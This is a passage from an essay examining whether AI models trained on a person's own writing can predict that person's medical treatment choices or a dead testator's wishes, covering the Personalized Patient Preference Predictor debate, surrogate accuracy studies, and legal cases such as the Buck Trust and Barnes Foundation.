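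Bioethicists have argued about such cases for decades, and they now also debate whether a language model trained on the patient's emails and messages would help. The newspaper publisher's trustees are in a similar position. Their large archive doesn't contain the answer to their question, but they have a model that will generate an answer anyway. It isn't obvious that they could learn anything from the model that they couldn't learn by reading her papers.

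### Deciding as the patient would have decided

In many countries, a relative decides for a patient like S under a rule called substituted judgment, which requires the surrogate to choose as the patient would if she were able to. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this rule into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and a claim that her surrogate ought to decide the same way. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

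Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, explain when the rule applies. Surrogates first look for wishes the patient expressed about her treatment, ideally in an advance directive written while she was well. If they find none, they infer her wishes from her values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. If they don't know those either, they choose what would benefit her most. Many patients never write a directive, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision, so surrogates often have to infer.

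Surrogate decision makers are often wrong about which treatments patients would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that compared patients' treatment preferences in hypothetical scenarios with their surrogates' predictions. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

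Surrogates' 68% accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates' accuracy seems to hover around chance, which is too harsh if the choice was between accepting and refusing a treatment, because random guessing would then be right 50% of the time. But a rule that always predicted the more popular option might have done as well as the relatives. Even a surrogate who remembered a patient's wishes perfectly could be out of date, because *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

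### Two predictors

The Patient Preference Predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler set out in detail in 2014, would replace the relative's guess with a statistical one. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various medical situations, and record facts such as their age, gender and religion. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes. When S arrived, the hospital would enter her characteristics and receive a probability that she would want the feeding tube. Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler imagined three ways to use the result: as an aid to discussion, as a default that holds unless a surrogate objects, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values can override.

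*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked 1,169 people whether they would want an AI to predict their treatment preferences if a car accident left them unable to decide. About 79% said yes and 15% said no. Critics have objected that a prediction based on the wishes of other young women ignores S's own reasons, even if it is correct.

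Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, tried to address this criticism by changing the data. Their Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts and health records. It could also learn from questionnaires about hypothetical treatments, or from games that make people trade one good against another. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how sure she would be.

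The P4 is therefore a person model for medical questions. Earp and colleagues cite the Dennett model as a sign that the P4 is feasible. But a model can pass for someone on philosophical questions without correctly predicting whether that person would accept a feeding tube.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the design cannot achieve its purpose. Her argument has four premises:

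1. A P4 has two jobs. Its answer should match what the patient would have chosen, and it should rest on evidence of her own values, because otherwise it is no improvement on the population predictor.
2. The patient's digital record either contains evidence relevant to the decision or doesn't.
3. If it does, people should examine that evidence directly, because the model's answer leaves out its context.
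4. If it doesn't, the base model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, so the answer doesn't rest on her values even if it happens to be correct.

A P4 is therefore either unnecessary or unhelpful, and Marchegiani adds that it can do harm in both cases. If the patient did talk about the decision, fine-tuning discards when she said it, whom she said it to and any sign that she was joking. If she didn't, her family may mistake a generic guess for her wish, especially if the model imitates her way of talking.

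Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, whom a car crash has left unconscious and brain-damaged. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralyzed. In one version of the case, Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than complete paralysis. A P4 would correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her message is better evidence because it was recent and came from a long, thoughtful conversation. In another version, her record contains nothing about medicine, religion or death, and the P4 predicts with equal confidence that she wants to stay on life support.

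Marchegiani thinks a third version is the most realistic. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that calls withdrawing life support from paralyzed people a sin, and she often repeated this online and to her family. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she kept giving her family the old view because she feared their judgment. A model trained on all of this would probably give her old view because more of the text expresses it, as DigiDan repeated Dennett's older opinion about robots.

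The loss of context is partly a design choice. A builder could keep the date and recipient with each message in the training text, and the model might then learn that Alice wrote differently to her friend than to her family. But it would then predict, perhaps correctly, that she would tell her family to keep her alive and tell her friend the opposite. Someone would still have to judge which she meant, and would want to read the messages first.

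### Many weak clues

A record can contain many weak clues, but the second premise treats evidence as either present or absent. Suppose Alice complained bitterly about needing help to wash after a knee operation, quit a job when her manager started checking her work, and refused lifts from friends even in the rain. None of these facts is about life support, and each is consistent with wanting to live at any cost, but together they may be strong evidence of what she would have chosen.

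Suppose each clue is 1.3 times as likely to appear in the record of someone who would refuse life support as in the record of someone who would accept it. If the odds start even, one clue raises the probability of refusal to 57%. Twelve independent clues multiply the odds by 1.3 twelve times, to about 23 to 1, or a probability of 96%, so the whole record would justify much more confidence than any single passage.

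A relative is unlikely to do this well. People remember vivid remarks, and few would read ten years of messages while someone was in intensive care. In such a case the third premise is false, because some relevant evidence is spread across many messages.

This is only an argument that a model could add something. The clues have to be independent, and often they aren't. If nine of the twelve come from the same miserable fortnight after the operation, those nine may be worth little more than one, leaving the equivalent of about four clues, which give only 74%. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next word, so the model may never combine the clues this way. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews improved survey predictions even though they seldom contained answers to moral questions. But they barely improved predictions in the money games, as we would expect from Marchegiani's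 fourth premise.

### Learning about one person from others

The figure of 1.3 has to come from data about other people. Alice's record can't show that people who hate being helped tend to refuse life support, because she never faced that choice. A model would have to learn of this tendency from surveys or the base model's training text. Marchegiani could fairly ask how this differs from the population predictor.

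In her example of a bad inference, people who order Chinese food and watch horror films refuse life support more often than others, and a model predicts on this basis that Alice would refuse. Even if the correlation were real, it would have nothing to do with what Alice valued. A prediction based on her hatred of depending on others would also use knowledge about other people, but it would rest on something she cared about and could have given as her reason.

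Marchegiani accepts some inference of this kind, since she counts discussions of religious values and attitudes to risk as relevant evidence. But that weakens her claim that people can simply read the record. A family that learns from Alice's emails that she was devout must still work out whether she would have wanted a ventilator, and they will use what they know about other devout people to do so.

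Nobody can see which sort of inference a fine-tuned model made. Marchegiani notes that current methods for tracing an answer back to training examples need a lot of computing power and work poorly when the model paraphrases. In a later reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest that a P4 could give reasons with its predictions. For example, it might cite an email from June 1990 in which John told Jack he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. That would be a good reason if the email existed. But language models can invent emails, so the family would have to look for it in the archive, and once they had found it they would hardly need the model.

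Another critic, Mertes, objects that an AI can only infer things about groups, which may misrepresent the individual. This is true of any probability about one person. A patient who is told he has a 70% chance of surviving an operation can reasonably use that figure, even though it comes from other patients who resembled him. Personal data changes the group, from women of S's age to people who wrote the kinds of things S wrote. In practice, though, very few people may have written such things and also faced her decision, which would leave the model little to learn from.

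### The same argument applied to a husband

Marchegiani's premises seem to apply to S's husband as well. If S told him something relevant, the doctors need only his report of it. Otherwise, he fills the gap with his own values or his ideas about people like her. By this reasoning, his judgment is unnecessary in the first case and unhelpful in the second.

Earp and colleagues answer several critics by comparing a P4 with relatives. Rzepiński and colleagues, for example, want certainty that a decision will match the patient's preferences, and Earp and colleagues answer that no surrogate could meet that standard. Others object that a P4 wouldn't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it would still help to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows exactly why.

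This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but a weaker one to Marchegiani, who wants relatives to decide with the patient's own statements in front of them. A husband also has evidence that a model lacks. He may remember S's face when they visited her grandmother in a nursing home, and the doctors can learn that only from him because nobody wrote it down. They can also ask him how he knows, and may notice if he hesitates.

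But the surrogate studies also raise a difficulty for Marchegiani. Relatives who had discussed treatment with the patient should have been in roughly the position of a family that has read Alice's message, yet they predicted no better than relatives who had not. They may have misremembered, or the conversations may have been vague, in which case exact quotations would help. Or relatives may hear what they hope to hear, and they could read a message the same way.

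### Prompts, weights and needles

Another critic, Sharadin, points out that features of a prompt that shouldn't matter, such as politeness and word choice, often change a language model's output. If a P4 answers no to "Should we stop the feeding?" and yes to "Should we let her go?", neither answer contradicts S's record, but the family has no reason to trust either one.

Earp and colleagues agree that this is a problem. They suggest combining the answers to many different prompts and adding safeguards, such as letting users choose only from well-tested prompts. This should make the answers steadier, but it could also hide wide disagreement between sensible wordings, which may mean that the record doesn't settle the question. A family should see the spread of answers as well as the average.

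Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worry that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the most common view in its original training text. Earp and colleagues treat this as an engineering problem. Builders can control how much of the network they retrain and how many times they train it on the patient's text, and only experiments will show what works. Adjusting these settings may help when the patient's text contains an unusual opinion that the base model would otherwise override, but it can't help when the text contains nothing relevant. More training on S's holiday emails would make the model sound more like her without giving it any evidence about her views on feeding tubes.

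Earp and colleagues also proposed training the model more heavily on the most relevant sources, such as medical records. Marchegiani replied that anyone who already knows which documents matter can just read them.

Researchers also disagree about what the P4 should predict. In response to Schwan, Earp and colleagues say it should predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose differently. For example, if a patient would have refused an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles, her doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs now that she is unconscious.

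This seems right as medicine, but it makes a P4 harder to test. Earp and colleagues propose checking predictions against what healthy volunteers say they would want in hypothetical scenarios. If a volunteer refuses an injection out of fear, a model that discounts the fear gets marked wrong. The researchers would have to decide which refusals express the volunteer's values, and the score would depend partly on those decisions.

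### Returning the passages instead

Marchegiani's alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, would quote the patient's exact words and write nothing on the patient's behalf. It relies on vector search, in which software turns each passage and the doctor's question into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and finds the passages that most closely match the question. It then presents these quotations as statements for and against the treatment, each with its date, source and a link to the original. The relatives and doctors interpret them.

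In a sample result for Alice, the statements against treatment include a July 2021 email to her sister about not wanting to live hooked up to machines. The statements in favor include a message to her partner, during an illness scare, saying that she didn't want to leave her children alone. If the record contained nothing relevant, the retriever would return nothing, or passages that were obviously irrelevant. A family could notice that more easily than a baseless sentence from a P4.

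The loss of privacy is a serious drawback. A search for Alice's views on illness might reveal to her husband that she was having an affair, and it would expose messages from friends who never agreed to this. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first. The retriever also doesn't resolve conflicting evidence. She considers this a strength because a single answer would hide the conflict, but it doesn't help relatives who find the decision itself unbearable.

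The sample result also shows that retrieval still involves prediction. It lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might not have wanted life support, and an email about the importance of her faith as a sign that she might have. But a registered donor may still want every effort made to keep them alive, and believers disagree about life support. Sorting the statements this way relies on assumptions about people in general. The family can read the statements and reject the sorting, which they can't do with a fine-tuned model, but the headings may still influence them.

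Vector search also favors passages that resemble the question. It would probably find Alice's remark about machines but miss her complaints about needing help to wash. It works best where the record addresses the question directly, and it may miss the scattered clues that a model might have learned from.

A retriever would find the publisher's editorials and speeches for her trustees but would not settle how much each concern mattered to her. The trustees would at least see that gap, whereas a person model would fill it without any sign that it had done so.

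A builder could combine the two designs. The software would retrieve passages, and a model would give two probabilities, one without any of the person's documents and one based on those passages. Suppose the model puts the chance that Alice would refuse life support at 70% knowing only her age and injuries, and at 72% after reading her messages. Her family would then know that her messages had barely changed the forecast. If the forecast rose to 95% instead, her family could read the passages and judge whether they justified the change. This would fix much of what makes a P4 misleading, though the second probability could still be wrong.

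### What researchers have tested

Nobody has yet published a test of whether a language model trained on a patient's own words can predict that patient's treatment choices. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they were working on a prototype but had not completed or formally tested it. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted any kind of preference predictor in the 18 years since the idea was first proposed.

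Starke and Jox, who doubted that a P4 would work soon, ran the closest real test with their colleagues. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another added clinical information, and a third added personal information such as people's values. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. The models learned from other people's survey answers and used none of the participants' own writing, so they are closer to Rid and Wendler's predictor with extra questions than to a P4, although Earp and colleagues call the work a "P4-like prototype".

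The result also looks less impressive next to a baseline. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences to be resuscitated* reports that 65.2% of respondents in the Swiss part of the same survey project wanted resuscitation. The samples may differ somewhat, but guessing "yes" for everyone would probably have scored about 65%, only five or six points below the best model. The partners scored around 58%, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study. Many partners answered that they didn't know, which may explain part of their low score. The hosts also report that basic facts such as age and sex predicted people's wishes better than their values did, which is a reason to doubt that personal information makes a large difference.

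Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chance were more likely to want resuscitation. A model that predicts their answers well is therefore partly predicting the effect of this misjudgment. A family that wants to know what the patient would have chosen with the right figures needs a different prediction, which can't be checked against these survey answers.

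Two other experiments used a language model, but with artificial patients. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on health and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, where random guessing would average 50%. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team simulated 605 kidney patients. GPT-4 correctly predicted a withheld choice 75.5% of the time from one earlier choice and 80% of the time from five.

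A current model might do better than GPT-4, but these experiments show only that a model can infer a person's priorities from a neat series of similar choices. Unlike the synthetic patients, real people joke with friends and hide doubts from their families, and they seldom leave a list showing how they would weigh one treatment against another.

Earp and colleagues have no direct evidence, so they cite the 2024 version of the interview study. They argue that a P4 with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 85% is accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers, while the surrogates' 68% is plain accuracy. If patients repeated their treatment choices 80% of the time, surrogates would also score 85% on that scale. Marchegiani also objects that the study put the interviews in the prompt, whereas a P4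 would be fine-tuned. She expects fine-tuning to do worse, but nobody has compared the two methods on patients' messages.

A fair test of Marchegiani's dilemma would need volunteers who let researchers search their messages and who give sealed answers about what treatment they would want in a range of situations. The researchers would compare three sets of predictions: those of the base model without the messages, those of a person model, and those of relatives who had read the passages a retriever found. The informative cases would be those where no passage states the answer. If the person model did better there than both the base model and the relatives, it would have found something in the record that the relatives had missed. If it only matched the base model, Marchegiani would be right about those cases.

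Mertes thinks the effort would be better spent on getting people to write advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have had limited success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning in advance changes the decisions made for people at the end of life. Ballantyne and Style propose having the P4 draft a directive while the person is well, which she would then correct. This would avoid much of the dispute, because the finished document would state her own decisions, and reading a draft is less work than starting from a blank form. Her corrections would also show where she differed from the model's predictions, information a later surrogate would find hardest to get elsewhere.

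## Wills, trusts and control by the dead

A will goes out of date much as an advance directive does, and judges have dealt with the resulting gaps for centuries. They use some rules to interpret a document and others to decide whether to change it. Only a few of these rules require judges to consider what the dead person would want now. A person model is used to predict those wishes, so its value in court depends on when those few rules apply.

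### Reading an unclear will

In England, a judge interpreting a will starts from the ordinary meaning of the words used by the testator, the person who made it. Stowe Family Law (2014) quotes Lord Neuberger, then president of the UK Supreme Court, as saying that the judge also considers the document's overall purpose, its other provisions, the facts the signer knew at the time, and common sense. The judge ignores direct evidence of what the signer privately intended. Lord Neuberger was describing contracts, but he held that the approach to wills should be the same. Regan, in *Common sense or a slippery slope*, describes this with the old image of the court putting itself in the testator's armchair.

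Suppose a man leaves his boat to "my nephew John", and he and his wife each have a nephew of that name. Under the armchair rule, the judge can consider that he sailed every summer with his wife's nephew. A letter telling a friend which John he meant is direct evidence of his intention, and the judge can consider it only under an exception in a 1982 statute. The exception applies if part of the will is meaningless, if its language is ambiguous on its face, or if the surrounding circumstances show that it is ambiguous, as two nephews called John would.

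Sometimes a will's words are clear but wrong, as in the UK Supreme Court's *Marley (Appellant) v Rawlings and another (Respondents) (Costs)* (2014). Alfred and Maureen Rawlings wanted matching wills, each leaving everything to the other and then to a man called Terry Marley. Their solicitor gave each of them the other's will to sign, and nobody noticed until Alfred, the survivor, died in 2006, leaving about £70,000. Without a valid will, the money would have gone to the couple's two sons. The court treated handing over the wrong papers as a clerical error and corrected the text, a remedy called rectification, so Marley inherited.

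English judges can also rectify a will when the drafter misunderstood the testator's instructions, but not when the drafter chose the words deliberately and was mistaken about their effect. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommends allowing rectification in that case too.

All these powers serve to recover an intention the testator had when signing. Schafer (2010), in *ZombAIs*, gives the example of a man who leaves property to "my grandchildren" without knowing that his son has a child outside marriage. A judge can ask what he meant by "grandchildren". Whether he would have included this child had he known is a separate question, about a choice he never made. A person model would answer both questions equally fluently, and a lawyer could easily present its guess about what he would have chosen as evidence of what he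 meant.

### When a court may change a trust

In a trust, a person called the settlor hands property to trustees, who must manage it for other people or for a charitable purpose. Trusts can outlast everyone who knew the settlor, so courts have broader powers to change them.

Goldman's *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* (2005) describes the older American rule, called deviation. A court can let trustees break a term of the trust if obeying it would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes because of circumstances the settlor neither knew of nor anticipated. Many states have since adopted a more permissive rule from the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. In the Massachusetts version, *Mass. General Laws c.203E § 412*, a change in response to unanticipated circumstances only has to further the trust's purposes. The court should follow "the settlor's probable intent" as far as practicable,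 which requires a prediction about the settlor. The same section also lets a court change administrative terms that have become impracticable or wasteful, but that provision doesn't mention intent.

Cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", deals with charitable gifts whose purpose has failed. In its traditional form it has three steps:

1. The court finds that the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal to carry out.
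2. It finds that the donor also had a more general wish to give to charity.
3. It redirects the money to another purpose within that general wish.

If a woman left money to a tuberculosis hospital that has closed, a model of her might help the court choose between a lung clinic and another hospital in the same town. But if the hospital is still treating patients, the case fails at step 1, even if a perfect model shows that she would now rather fund cancer research.

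Settlors can also leave decisions to the trustees. In a discretionary trust, the trustees might decide each year how much to give to each of the settlor's children and grandchildren. Courts seldom interfere if the trustees act honestly, consider what is relevant and use the power for its proper purpose. The settlor can guide them with a letter of wishes, a private document asking them, say, to help pay for a first house but not a first car. Trustees should take the letter into account, but they don't have to obey it.

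A trust protector is someone the settlor names, often a friend or a lawyer, who may have the power to veto payments, replace trustees or amend the terms of the trust. Unlike a letter of wishes, a protector can respond to events. But protectors die too, and their successors may never have met the settlor, which is one reason a family might want an AI model.

### Mrs Buck's oil shares

Beryl Buck, a doctor's widow without children, lived in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. Dale (1987) recounts in *The Buck Trust* that Buck signed five wills between 1961 and 1973, all limiting her charitable money to use in Marin. When she died in 1975, her estate included 69,156 shares in an oil company, which the estate valued for tax at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for $253 million, almost 22 times as much.

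The San Francisco Foundation, which made grants in five counties, distributed the money. In its own account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation recalls giving far more to Marin, the wealthiest county in the Bay Area, than to all the others combined. In 1984 it asked a court to let it spend some of the income in the other four counties. It argued under cy-près that spending everything in Marin had become "impracticable" because the fund was so large and the needs elsewhere were greater, though it didn't claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs.

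Supporters of the change also argued that Mrs Buck might have wanted it. John Simon, a Yale professor, called the rise in the shares' value a "posthumous surprise". He pointed out that foundations usually cover a wider area when they have more money, and that she might have wished to share an unexpected fortune with Marin's neighbors. John Elliott Cook, her lawyer and next-door neighbor, replied that she would have wanted the limit whatever the size of the gift. The Bucks had told him that the shares were worth much more than their market price and that he shouldn't sell them. This suggests that she expected a large increase, though perhaps not one this large.

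Judge Homer Thompson refused to hear evidence about needs in other counties. After nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its request and resigned. Other parties still wanted to spend money outside Marin, so Thompson had to rule. He refused the change, finding that Mrs Buck had intended the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". The newly created Marin Community Foundation took over the grants, according to its *Our History*. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees.

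A model of Mrs Buck could have supported Simon or Cook, but it probably would not have changed the result. Trustees could clearly still spend money on charity in Marin, and Dale thinks the foundation could win only if a higher court broadened the meaning of "impracticable". The model's prediction would have mattered more under the Massachusetts rule, but it would have had to be based on five wills with the same restriction, all signed before the shares were worth a fortune.

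### Dr Barnes's paintings

Albert Barnes grew up poor in Philadelphia, made his money from an antiseptic and bought modern art when many people thought it grotesque. In 1922 he created a foundation in the suburb of Lower Merion to teach art by his own method, which relied on hanging paintings beside tools and other objects for students to compare. He feuded with Philadelphia's elite and almost never lent a picture. The foundation's governing document required that the paintings stay "in exactly the places they are" once he and his wife had died.

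WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings* lists other restrictions, including short public hours and a ban on selling paintings. After Barnes died in 1951, the foundation went to court at least 20 times to change his terms. Goldman blames the cost of constant litigation and Barnes's limits on investment for using up the endowment. By 2002 the foundation was in serious financial trouble, and three Philadelphia foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the gallery moved downtown and the board grew from five members to fifteen.

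In January 2004 Judge Stanley Ott approved the larger board as an administrative change but wanted proof that moving the gallery was the least drastic way to save the foundation. He ordered the trustees to find out whether they could raise $50 million by selling land or art that didn't hang in the gallery. In December he allowed the move, agreeing that the foundation had to relocate to avoid going broke, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). The new building opened in 2012 and reproduces the old rooms, so the paintings hang in the same places relative to one another.

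In 2023 the same court went further and let the foundation lend some of the paintings. The Barnes Foundation (2023) reported that the court thought this served Barnes's stated mission of promoting education and appreciation of art. ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes' Shaken Foundation* (2023) objected that his intent "couldn't be clearer", because his document forbids loans.

Goldman, who admits he wanted the gallery near his apartment, thinks the court should have decided the 2004 case by asking only "What would Barnes do?" Barnes's quarrels with the Philadelphia establishment suggest that he would have refused the move. But in his trust document, he directed that the assets go to an institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs if the trust became impossible to run. Goldman concludes that nobody can know what Barnes would have decided.

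The two courts reached opposite results partly because the Buck Trust had more money than its donor planned for, so it could easily do as she asked, while the Barnes Foundation had too little. How the purpose was described also mattered. The Barnes trustees used Barnes's own words, advancing education and the appreciation of the fine arts, which made the suburban gallery only a means to that end. If his purpose was to teach his method far from the museum world, the move might have defeated it. A model might have helped identify Barnes's purpose, which matters because a court applying deviation won't move an institution whose location was an essential part of the donor's purpose.

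The model's answer would have depended heavily on the briefing. A model of Barnes asked to choose between bankruptcy and a move to downtown Philadelphia might choose the move. If the briefing also mentioned his unused country estate, worth $16 million, the model might choose to sell that first. Living donors had also set the terms of the choice. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* reports that Ott gave weight to the backing of these donors, whom a witness called "alpha donors".

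There was also hardly anyone to challenge the trustees' account of Barnes. The state attorney general was supposed to test the request, but Ott complained that the attorney general's office "merely sat as second chair" to the foundation's lawyer. If the trustees had built a model of Barnes from an archive they controlled, it would have met almost no opposition.

### How long the dead may decide

Charitable trusts can last forever, which is why they need cy-près, but the rule against perpetuities traditionally prevented family trusts from doing so. The rule voids a gift unless it is certain from the start that anyone who becomes entitled to it will do so no later than 21 years after the death of somebody already alive.

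Suppose a man with one son and no grandchildren leaves a fund to "my first grandchild to reach 30". The son could have a daughter next year and die a year later, and everyone else now alive could die soon afterward. The daughter would then turn 30 more than 21 years after their deaths, so the gift is void, even if the son is likely to live to eighty. If the man had written 21, the gift would be valid, because any child of the son who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of his death, plus an allowance for pregnancy. In effect, people can provide for those they know and for the childhood of the next generation, but not much beyond that.

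Legislators have weakened the rule. England now allows a fixed period of 125 years for new trusts. South Dakota abolished its rule in 1983, and other American states followed, partly to attract trust business. Some now let trusts last for a thousand years or forever. The obvious objection to such a trust is that its founder can't respond to events. A person model appears to overcome this objection.

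### Limits that rest on ignorance

Some reasons for limiting dead-hand control would be weaker if an accurate model of the dead person existed. One defense of the perpetuities rule is that people can judge the needs of children they have met but not of descendants born a century later. A model that kept the settlor's values and learned about those descendants would weaken this argument. It would also ease the fear that judges and trustees attribute their own preferences to the dead. If a court had good evidence of what Mrs Buck herself would have done, it would have less reason to assume that she would have behaved like a typical foundation.

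An accurate model could justify loosening a restriction as well as keeping it. Barnes might have preferred moving his gallery downtown to letting it go bankrupt. If so, an accurate model of him would have given the trustees better grounds for the move than a broad description of his purpose did. But disputes over trusts are often about which of two cherished aims a settlor would have given up, and testers have the least evidence that models are accurate on such questions.

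### Limits that remain

Other limits protect the living, and better knowledge of the dead person's wishes doesn't weaken them. A father may leave his daughter an income only while she lives in the family house. That condition restricts where she can live whether or not a model confirms that he meant it. Under a nineteenth-century English rule, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to the whole of a trust can agree to end it and take the property, even if the settlor would have objected. But in most American states, if the settlor is dead, a court will usually refuse to end the trust early while one of the settlor's important purposes remains unfulfilled. A model that confirmed such a purpose could help keep the beneficiaries bound in those states.

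Courts may also refuse to carry out a dead person's instructions because they are wasteful. In *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust*, a Missouri case from 1975, a woman had directed her executor to demolish her house in St. Louis and sell the land. The house was worth about $40,000, but after the cost of demolition her estate would have been left with about $650. Her neighbors sued, and the appeals court stopped the demolition as contrary to public policy. Her wishes were clear, so nobody needed a model to find out what she wanted. The San Francisco Foundation's complaint about Marin was also about waste, and it would have been just as strong if Mrs Buck had foreseen the exact price of her shares.

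The broadest objection comes from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property without using it up. Jefferson argued that if a man could charge his debts to his land forever, he could use up in his lifetime what later generations would have lived on, and the land would belong to the dead. In Jefferson's view, land returns to society when its owner dies, and heirs receive it only because society's laws give it to them.

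Jefferson calculated how long one generation could bind the next. Using French mortality tables, he estimated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that a debt should lapse after about 19 years, because most of the people who had agreed to it would be dead, and he applied the same limit to constitutions. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements and can fairly owe something for them. People in Philadelphia can see Barnes's paintings only because he bought them and kept them together, so it seems reasonable that his conditions should count for something, though this doesn't show that they should count forever. Jefferson's argument doesn't depend on the wishes of the dead being hard to discover, so an accurate model of those wishes doesn't weaken it.

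A model may even strengthen the case for limits on control by the dead. A written instruction covers only some situations, and the living have to decide the rest. Barnes left no instruction about what to do if his foundation went broke and three other foundations offered to rescue it. A model of him would have given an answer to this and to any later question, including minor ones such as the opening hours of the new café. The more accurate the model was, the harder it would have been for trustees to say that he had left the matter to them.

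A practical argument for obeying donors is that people may give less if courts rewrite their gifts. Dale notes that many people made this argument during the Buck case, but says he knew of no data on it.

### A model as evidence

In 2010, Schafer proposed using a model of a person to help interpret that person's will. The testator would train the system by answering questions about ethics and family, correct its answers, and decide when it was good enough to use. Schafer argued that it would succeed if it predicted the testator's interpretation of the will more accurately than a judge who had only the document. For legal purposes, it might also have to do better than chance, a requirement he linked to the civil standard of proof, that a claim is more likely true than not.

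Doing better than chance is too weak a test. Suppose the other evidence makes it 80% likely that a man would have excluded the unknown grandchild, but a model that is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions predicts that he would have included the child. The odds of inclusion start at 1 to 4. If the model's errors are equally common in both directions, its answer multiplies those odds by 60/40, or 1.5. The probability of inclusion rises to only about 27%, so the court should still exclude the child. Even 27% is too high if the model learned from the same letters the judge has read, because those letters would then count twice.

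The answers the testator gave to train the model are better evidence than the model's later output because they are her own words. A court could treat them much like a letter to her solicitor. Ordinary conversations with a chatbot may also end up in court. Cozen O'Connor's *A Caution About Using AI Tools During Estate Planning* describes a hypothetical parent who asks an AI tool whether she can leave more to her daughter than to her son, then emails the explanation to the daughter. The son's lawyers might later use both the chat and the email to argue about bias or undue influence.

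Judges may be wary of text a model has reworded. Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* describes a burial dispute in which two witnesses said they had used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. The judge gave their statements less weight because he could not be sure they were in the witnesses' own words. Unlike those witnesses, a dead testator can't confirm any of the words her model produces.

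### Signatures and people who stand to gain

Under the Wills Act 1837, which Law Gazette quotes, an English will must be in writing, and the testator must sign or acknowledge it in front of two witnesses who are present together. These formalities make forgery harder and distinguish a decision from a passing remark. A model that could name a new heir would in effect be making an unsigned will after the testator's death.

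The Law Commission recommends relaxing the formalities for wills by letting courts accept any record "made by the testator" that shows clear and genuine intentions, including electronic documents and recordings, provided those intentions had not changed by the time of death. A video of a woman training her model might qualify, but an answer the model gave a year after her funeral would not, because she didn't make it. In Canada, the law firm Miller Thomson reports that a Saskatchewan court in 2024 accepted an iPad message titled "my holographic will", which the dead person had written, while an Ontario case shows that courts there remain strict about unsigned electronic documents.

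The person who builds the model may also inherit. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and Digital Afterlife* (2026) warns that a relative could lawfully use an American's emails and recordings to make an AI version of them, unless their estate plan forbids it. English law already addresses a similar conflict of interest by normally barring a witness to a will from inheriting under it. The Law Commission has proposed extending this bar to witnesses' cohabitants and letting courts infer undue influence when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. A court could likewise refuse to consider a model built by anyone who benefits from its answer, unless the testator had tested and approved it herself.

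Even with her approval, other problems would remain. Schafer worries that someone could hack such a system after the owner's death and speak through it. AI could also influence a person while still alive, and Annino (2026), in *The Fifth Inheritance*, asks who would be responsible if an elderly parent grew close to an AI companion and changed an estate plan because of their conversations.

### A model as adviser or trustee

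Advising trustees is a more promising use because the law already allows for such advice. A model could work like a letter of wishes that answers follow-up questions. The trustees would still make the decision, so the formality rules would not be a problem, and they could reject the advice if a beneficiary's needs had changed.

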